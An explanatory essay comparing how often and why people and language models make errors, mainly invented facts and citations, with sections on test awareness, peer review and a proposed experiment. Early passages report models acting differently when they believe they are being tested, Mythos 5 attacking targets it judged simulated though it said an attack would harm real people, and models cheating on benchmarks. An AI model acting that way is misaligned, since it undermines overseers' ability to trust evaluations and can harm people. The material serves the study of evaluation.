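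All six models respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that models will behave better in a test. Much seemed to depend on what a model inferred the test was about. Models respected the warning 61 percent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23 percent of the time when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick.

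Those two percentages alone don't establish a cause, since confusing scenarios might both hide the purpose and make failure more likely. But Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right purpose and telling them the wrong one moved their success rates substantially in opposite directions. This is good evidence that a model's view of the purpose affects its behaviour. The size of the gap is less certain, because the test cases only roughly matched the real ones.

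OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. The test can therefore still help rank models, but comparing models with people requires their error rates in real use. Suppose people ignore 30 percent of warnings at work. A model that ignores 50 percent in a test but 20 percent at work would look worse than people when it is better.

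Companies don't always publish the information needed to correct for a model's awareness that it is being tested. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found that this awareness had influenced at least one choice in 43 percent of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum user cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether it made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

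More realistic tests can help. In *UK AISI ALIGNMENT EVALUATION CASE-STUDY*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated work in an AI laboratory, and four models could not reliably distinguish the simulation from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes simulations in which models showed about as much awareness of testing as in real use. In 8 of 11 comparisons where the rate of a kind of misbehaviour had changed considerably between models, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the old model's rate did. But OpenAI warns that a setting that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next, so researchers have to keep checking.

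A model's apparent belief that a situation is simulated doesn't fully excuse what it does there. After the incident in AISI's test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues put Mythos 5 in simulated copies of the situation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

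### People who know that someone is watching

People may also change their behaviour when they know someone is observing them, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. The name comes from a factory where, in the 1920s and 1930s, workers supposedly produced more whether the lighting got brighter or dimmer. *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking* notes that critics have attacked both the original studies and the vague use of the term. McCambridge, Witton and Elbourne (2014), in *Systematic review of the Hawthorne effect*, found 19 studies designed to measure it and concluded that researchers needed new concepts for the effects of taking part in research.

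Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, reviewed 28 studies that filmed people. On average, 48 percent of participants noticed the camera and 15 percent said that it had changed their behaviour. The evidence is weak because the results varied enormously between studies, most of which relied on self-reports. Only two studies reported both figures. Among participants who noticed the camera, 80 percent changed their behaviour in the study that relied on self-reports, compared with 9.8 percent in the study that used an objective measure.

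The 96 percent for Mythos 5.2 and the 48 percent for people measure different things, so they do not show that models are twice as aware of observation. The first is the share of one model's runs in which it considered whether the situation was a test, and the second is the share of individuals who noticed a camera. Somebody who has agreed to take part in a study knows that it is a study, even if they never notice the camera.

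The parallel is closer in what changes behaviour. Herath and colleagues cite research in which people reacted most when they knew the hypothesis, and Hsu and Arnesen's models reacted to the stated purpose of the test. But almost any system that adapts to what others seem to want would do the same, so this is weak evidence of a shared cause. Researchers could test the parallel by giving people the same task and warning some of its real purpose, some of a false one and others only that they were taking a test.

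The effect could also bias direct comparisons of people and models. If people take more care than usual when observed and models do worse, as Hsu and Arnesen's models did, a laboratory comparison will exaggerate how often models err relative to people.

### What peer review can and can't check

In peer review, a few specialists read a paper before a journal publishes it. They can point out a missing comparison group or a conclusion that goes beyond the data. But they usually see only the manuscript, so they are unlikely to notice that a company has left out inconvenient cases. They also miss many errors in the manuscript itself, as the BMJ experiment with planted errors showed.

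The driving studies show why readers shouldn't use peer review to decide which evidence to accept. The paper by Waymo's researchers passed peer review, while the independent study from the insurers' institute was a preprint. A reader who accepted only peer-reviewed work would discard the independent study and keep the one by the company that stands to gain.

Both studies favoured Waymo's cars although they handled unreported human crashes differently, so their agreement is more convincing than either result alone. However, both relied on Waymo's reports of its crashes and miles, so an error in those reports could have skewed both results. Insurance claims are a useful further check because people injured by a car can make a claim whatever the company reports.

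Independence from the maker matters most when the maker chooses which cases to count, but outside testers can have interests too. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and each could have gained by making its rival look bad. Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. That finding is more credible because it went against Anthropic's interest. But Anthropic also acknowledged that its setup might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, so a test by an outsider isn't necessarily fair.

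Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings, but it developed 12 new benchmarks with the chipmaker Nvidia, whose models it also tests. Nvidia's models were among the worst for cheating, so that result shows no sign of favouritism.

Preregistration means publishing the design and planned analysis before collecting the data. This makes it harder to try several analyses and report only the most striking one. But it can't fix a design that lacks a comparison. Vaid preregistered all 17 experiments on cheating agents, but none included people. Herath and colleagues also registered their review in advance, yet the studies they reviewed scored between one and six out of nine for quality.

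Open data let others find mistakes that reviewers missed. Dujmović and colleagues used Zhou and Firestone's data to show how weakly people agreed with a classifier. But Tesla had published only its final figures, so Goodall couldn't explain why the company's crash rates had changed.

Researchers can replicate a study by rerunning the same model on the same items, but this shows only whether the first result was a fluke of those runs. To learn how far the finding extends, they need to test new items and other models. Järviniemi and colleagues reproduced the behaviour from AISI's incident in simulations and found similar results in models from other companies. Other findings have held up less well. For example, the benefit of reducing a model's attention to a stated belief mostly didn't carry over to other models.

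For a claim about shared errors, I generally trust published responses and an independent replication more than peer review alone, because they let other people find errors after publication too.

### How long a finding about a model lasts

By the time a study is published, its results for AI models are more likely to be out of date than its results for people, whose abilities usually change slowly. For example, Brodeur and colleagues' study of o1 appeared in a journal after newer models had replaced o1.

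Once a company withdraws a model, outsiders can't run it again. Some of OpenAI's published cases involved unreleased models, which outsiders may never have been able to run. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with public weights. For other models, researchers should save every response along with the exact version, settings and date, so that others can reanalyse the results even if they can't repeat the test.

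How far a finding applies to the next version depends on the claim. If one language model has made an error, later releases don't change the fact that a language model can make it, but an error rate may change with every release. The share of audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a choice also changed, rising from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 to 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. OpenAI says evidence that justified confidence in one generation may not be enough for the next.

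A finding about the cause of an error may hold for longer if the cause is something several versions of a system share, such as their training text. Researchers still have to test whether it does. The simplest way is to give the old and new versions the same items while the old version is still available, and to add some new items in case the original ones have entered the training data.

### Which evidence suits which claim

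No single ranking of evidence works for every claim, so the table gives a separate order for each.

| Claim | Strongest evidence | Weaker evidence | Little or no help |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error is possible | One verified case with a full record | A summary of a case | An analogy |
| Same rate | A matched test or field records with exposure for both sides, and an equivalence test | Separate studies of people and machines on nearly the same task | Incident counts or a machine's rate alone |
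| Same conditions | An experiment that varies the same condition for both | A machine experiment set beside older studies of people | Equal overall error rates |
| Same items | Every response from both, with several people per item | Average results for groups of items | Equal overall error rates |
| Same wrong answers | Free answers from both to the same items | Multiple-choice answers with several wrong options | Questions with only two options |
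| Same cause | An intervention that removes the supposed cause in both | An intervention on the machine and matching behaviour in people | A resemblance that many causes could produce |

Peer review, independence, preregistration and replication make a study more credible, but they don't change what it tested. A study of AI systems alone can't show that people err at the same rate, even if it is peer-reviewed, preregistered and replicated. An unreviewed preprint that tests both people and AI systems can provide some evidence, and the next step is to check its data.

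The source's interests also matter differently from row to row. A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, so its admission is strong evidence that the failure happened. But it has good reason to want a low published error rate, so outsiders should check that figure, including how the company counted the occasions when nothing went wrong.

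## One claim tested: people and language models both invent facts

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a journalist that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", with the proviso that it depends on how you measure it (Business Today, *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now*, 2025). The remark is about both how often models hallucinate and how their hallucinations differ from people's. It doesn't specify a task or a group of people. It is also unclear which models he meant, since Benzinga presented the remark as a claim about Anthropic's latest ones.

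Others have compared how the errors arise. In 2023, two researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote that people fill gaps in their knowledge with learnt associations, and that language models also fill gaps, but for different reasons and without understanding what they write. Kalai and colleagues compared the conditions that lead to errors, writing that language models, like students in an exam, guess when a blank answer earns nothing.

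Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, had rejected such comparisons before Amodei spoke. His *Humans versus Machines* lists reasons why people say false things: they lie, misremember, fail to think, take drugs or have a mental disorder. A model's statements, he argues, all come from one process, reconstructing likely words, whether they are true or false. He adds that human error does not fix the limitations of the current approach to AI.

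That last point is sound for an engineer trying to build a reliable machine, who gains nothing from learning that people are unreliable. It is less useful to a hospital deciding whether a doctor or a model should draft its letters. Marcus's argument about causes is also incomplete. Models don't take drugs, but people who misremember a reference usually haven't taken any either, and the list doesn't show that their errors arise differently from a model's.

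### Hallucination and confabulation

In this comparison, a hallucination is a confident false statement by a model. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes a model that was asked three times for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. A confabulation is a false account that a person gives without intending to deceive.

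"Hallucination", as applied to language models, covers more kinds of error than "confabulation" does in people. A student who makes up a reference to pass an exam is bluffing, not confabulating, but if a model makes up the same reference, it counts as a hallucination whatever produced it. Comparing models' hallucinations only with people's confabulations therefore leaves out human lies and bluffs, which makes people look better. In medicine, "hallucination" instead means perceiving something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room.

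Researchers also count different things as hallucinations. Some count any statement the cited source doesn't support, even if it is true, while others count wrong answers to factual questions. *New sources of inaccuracy* argues that AI hallucinations are a distinct form of misinformation, and opens with Google's AI Overview repeating an April Fool's story about microscopic bees that power computers. The example only weakly supports the argument, because people also mistake satire for fact, and the model didn't invent the story.

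### How often people misreport their sources

Psychologists can get healthy people to confabulate, which means sincerely giving false reasons or reporting false memories. In one kind of experiment, people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, the experimenter secretly hands them the other photograph, and many then explain why they chose that one. In another, people hear a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", and many later remember hearing "sleep", which was not on the list. These experiments are a poor guide to how often people confabulate in ordinary life, because researchers design the tasks to produce such errors.

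Scientific papers offer a more useful human error rate, because anyone can compare a statement with the source it cites. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 quotations (statements backed by a reference). They estimate that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way and 8.0 percent contained a major error. The studies varied so much that another one like them could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent.

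Not all of these errors are inventions. One paper referred to "42 patients" when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients, which looks like careless reading. The total also includes citations of a review instead of the original research. Major errors are closer to invention. Some authors stated that a kind of short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and cited sources that didn't mention the condition. The rate of major errors, 8 percent, is therefore the nearest human figure to a model's rate of unsupported claims. But nobody can tell from a paper whether its author misremembered the source, copied the reference without reading it, or misrepresented it on purpose.

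The error rate has not improved over the decades that the studies cover. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier review by the same two researchers (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4 percent. The rate has fallen since then because the calculation changed. Papers often cite one source several times, but some studies reported only the number of sources. The new review estimates the number of quotations in those studies, which lowers the error rate. The new method gives 17.0 percent for the older studies alone.

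People have also cited works that don't exist. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* quotes Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the New England Journal of Medicine, who warned long before language models that cited sources may be "occasionally even imaginary". One editor's remark can't show how often this happens, and the 2025 review doesn't either, because it covers only errors of content.

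### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual knowledge, measures a model's accuracy separately from how it responds when it lacks the answer. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest "hallucination rate", at 4 percent.

This hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined, so it is not the share of answers that are false. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 5 wrong and declines 5. Its hallucination rate is 50 percent. Another gets 40 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 48. Its rate is 20 percent, although it gives more than twice as many false answers.

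Amodei's proviso about measurement therefore matters a lot. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, it got about 59 percent right and 5 percent wrong, and declined or only partly answered the rest. The test has no human results, but few people could match that accuracy across law, medicine, engineering and the humanities. Yet somebody who knew almost none of the answers and said so would have a lower hallucination rate than the model.

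Models differ widely in how readily they decline to answer. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, found that two of three leading models guessed on almost every factual question they couldn't answer correctly, while the Jais models mostly answered that they didn't know. In an older example from Kalai and colleagues' research, described in IBM's *The hidden incentives driving AI hallucinations*, OpenAI's o4-mini looked more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but was wrong 75 percent of the time because it guessed far more often. A claim that models invent facts more or less often than people therefore has to name the model to be testable.

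### Missing papers and misquoted papers

Readers need different checks to catch a reference to a paper that doesn't exist and a false statement about a real one. They can catch the first by searching for the paper's title, but they have to read the paper to catch the second. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two postgraduates checked about 120 statements in around ten hours, or about five minutes per statement.

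Fan and colleagues asked models difficult questions about law, research, medicine and programming, and told them to cite sources for their claims. An automated judge then looked up and read each source. A reference failed if the work didn't exist or the model had its details wrong. A claim counted as a hallucination if the reference failed or the source didn't support the claim. Subtracting failed references from all hallucinations leaves the claims that misreport a correctly cited source. The table shows the result for the research questions.

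| Model | Failed reference | Correct reference, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, from memory | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2, with web search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, from memory | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Web search removed most of the failed references for both models. It also halved the misreported sources for Claude, but barely changed them for GPT-5.2. One likely reason misreporting persisted is that the models could not open many papers in PDF form, so they described papers they had correctly found but not read. Some of the researchers in Baethge and Jergas's review may also have described papers they had not read.

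These results don't show that the models misreport sources three to six times as often as medical researchers. Fan and colleagues chose hard questions, half of them about little-cited papers, while researchers choose what to write about and can spend weeks on it. The automated judge may also have counted slips that human checkers would call minor, and it disagreed with the postgraduates on about 12 percent of judgements about content. Newer models have since replaced both models in the table.

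Invented references have also reached the courts. freeCodeCamp reproduces a chart showing 1,633 catalogued court filings that contained AI hallucinations by mid-June 2026. Business Today notes that Anthropic's own legal team had to apologise for a false citation that Claude produced. These cases show that the failure happens in serious work, but we can't calculate how often from them, because nobody knows how many filings people have drafted with a model's help. Each case also involved a human error, since somebody submitted the filing without catching the mistake.

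### Doctors and a model summarise the same hospital stays

Few studies have measured the facts invented by people and by a model on the same task. The best example is Williams, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*. A discharge summary tells a patient's other doctors what happened in hospital. The researchers took 100 stays of three to six days at a San Francisco hospital. Physicians had already written a summary of each stay, and the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write another from the notes. Two hospital physicians then checked both versions against the full notes without knowing which was which, and sorted the errors into inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations.

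| Errors per summary | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The model made 60 percent more errors than the physicians, but no more hallucinations. The difference in hallucinations was not statistically significant. If the two sets of summaries are treated as independent, the 90 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.20 fewer hallucinations per summary for the model to about 0.04 more. This is evidence against the model having invented much more than the physicians did, but it may have invented considerably less.

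The physicians' figure may be too high. Physicians have often met the patient and may know things that nobody put in the notes. The reviewers had only the notes, so they could have counted a true statement from memory as a hallucination. The model's only information about the patient came from the notes. To separate invention from undocumented knowledge, researchers would have to ask physicians soon after they wrote a summary where each unsupported statement came from.

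Reviewers also rated how much harm each error could do, from 0 to 7. The average was almost the same for the model's errors (1.35) and the physicians' (1.34). Because the model made more errors, its summaries scored worse as a whole (0.84 compared with 0.36), though both scores were low. Eleven errors could have caused permanent harm or worse, six by the model and five by physicians. Ten of these were omissions, one was an inaccuracy and none was a hallucination, so a hospital that judged the two only by how often they invent facts would have missed all eleven.

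*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports a similar result. Ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patients' records reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Hallucinations can still be dangerous. One summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record called it "moderate". Williams and colleagues' reviewers might have called that an inaccuracy instead of a hallucination, which is another reason not to compare hallucination counts across studies.

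A larger Dutch study checked less thoroughly for invented facts. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, compared 292 pairs of summaries, each with one by a physician and one by GPT-4o. Blinded clinicians gave the two similar scores for correctness and reported no hallucinations by the model. But they did not have the patients' full records, so they could notice medically implausible statements but would probably have missed a plausible invention, such as the wrong dose of a common drug. Both reviewers of a pair trusted 95.5 percent of the physicians' summaries and 85.3 percent of the model's. Style may explain part of that gap, since in the team's earlier work clinicians could usually tell which summaries a model had written.

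### What is known about the causes

According to the gap-filling account, models invent facts when they lack knowledge. Fan and colleagues tested this by asking models short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others made up for the test. The models tended to guess about the obscure ones and were more likely to decline to answer about the made-up ones. Models therefore seem more likely to invent facts about things they know slightly than about things they don't know at all.

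Research on the internals of one of Anthropic's models suggests how a model comes to invent facts. According to Naru News, a circuit that produces "I don't know" is on by default, and a signal that a name is familiar switches it off. If the name is familiar but the model doesn't know the answer, the signal can still fire, and the model makes something up. The model therefore apparently has a partial check on whether it should answer, although the check depends on whether the name is familiar, not on whether the answer is true. Such a check is hard to reconcile with Marcus's view that true and false statements simply come from the same process.

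Missing knowledge can't be the whole explanation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose which of two candidates fitted a question, and separately tested whether they knew the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and the fact that supported the right one. At one setting, a Claude model knew both facts in 76 percent of cases and still chose wrongly in 19 percent of those. Such cases made up 61 percent of its errors, while cases where it knew neither fact made up at most 5.5 percent. The model often had the knowledge but failed to use it, which is a failure of performance rather than competence. Choosing the wrong one of two names is a milder failure than inventing a third, so the proportions may differ for invented facts.

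Some invented facts look like mixed-up memories. Mind Matters' *Insights into why chatbots hallucinate, spewing false information* quotes Gary Marcus on a model's false claim that he had a pet chicken called Henrietta. Another man named Gary had illustrated a book with "Henrietta" in its title, and Marcus suspects that this led to the claim. A person could also confuse two Garys, so similar names could plausibly cause errors in both people and models, but one anecdote about a model and a guess about people are very little evidence for this.

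Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, argues in the Scientific American article *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* that there is a deeper difference between people and models. His team asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and explain their ratings. The models' ratings were often similar to people's, but people appealed to facts and experience, while the models' reasons reflected patterns in language. He concludes that a model can't know when it is hallucinating because it can't represent truth.

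The reasons people and models give for their judgments are weak support for such a strong conclusion. People who defend a photograph they never chose give reasons that can't have produced their choice, so their stated reasons for trusting a newspaper may not describe how they judged it. A model's stated reasons may be no more reliable. The models that decline to discuss invented artworks also show some ability to tell what they know from what they don't, whether or not that amounts to representing truth.

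### An experiment that could settle more of it

Researchers could test the different versions of the claim together. They would compare 200 medical researchers, who cite papers as part of their job, with several current models. The test would use 100 medical papers published after the models' training ended, with ten questions on each. Six of the ten would have an answer in the paper. Two would ask for something the paper never reports, such as how many patients dropped out. The last two would ask for another paper that supports a given statement, and for half of these statements no such paper would exist. Everyone could answer "I don't know" or "I found none", and would have the same search tool.

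Each researcher would get five papers and their 50 questions, about four hours' work at five minutes a question. Every question would have ten human answers. The models would get the same papers and answer every question ten times, because an occasional invention can be missed in a single run. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the best model scored 92.4 percent on Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time.

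People and models would state how confident they are in each answer, from 0 to 100 percent. An answer given with at least 75 percent confidence would count as an invention if its source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The researchers should fix that threshold in advance and publish the results for other thresholds too, in case people and models use the scale differently. Omissions and less confident errors need separate counts, since the discharge summaries show how much harm omissions can do.

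An assistant would put all the answers into one format, with a claim, a source and a page number, so that style doesn't reveal who wrote them. Two specialists would check each answer against its source, record the type of any error and rate its potential harm. They would also guess whether a person or a model wrote each answer, to test the blinding.

Journal editors and clinicians who rely on such papers would set the margin before anyone sees the results. A pilot would show how many questions and participants that margin requires. The analysis has to account for differences between people and for questions about the same paper.

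Half the researchers and half the model's runs would lose a point for each wrong answer, while the others would lose nothing. Points would decide part of the researchers' pay, but for the model they would only be described in its instructions. If the penalty changed people's answers but not the model's, the model might still be guessing because its training rewarded guessing. Testing that would require retraining the model with the penalty.

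The other condition tests the effect of familiarity. Before answering, people and models would read passages that mention half of the drugs and authors in the unanswerable questions but contain nothing that helps answer them. If misplaced familiarity causes invention, both should make up more answers about the names they have just seen than about the rest.

| Claim | Result that would support it |
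|---|---|
| Same rate | The 90 percent interval for the difference in inventions lies entirely inside the margin |
| Same conditions | The penalty lowers the rate of invention in both people and models, and familiar names raise it in both |
| Same items | Error consistency between a person and a model is close to that between two people, calculated separately for each type of question |
| Same wrong answers | When a person and a model both invent an answer to a question, they give the same one about as often as two people do |
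| Same cause | Replacing the familiar names with new ones removes most of the inventions in both, and suppressing the model's familiarity signal does so without new names |

Even the result in the last row would leave some doubt about people, because researchers can remove familiar names but can't switch off a person's feeling of familiarity.

If Amodei is right, models will invent facts less often than people, so the whole interval for the difference in rates (models minus people) will lie below zero. The models' inventions will also rarely match people's. Reviewers used to human errors would then have fewer inventions to catch, but could find each one harder to anticipate.
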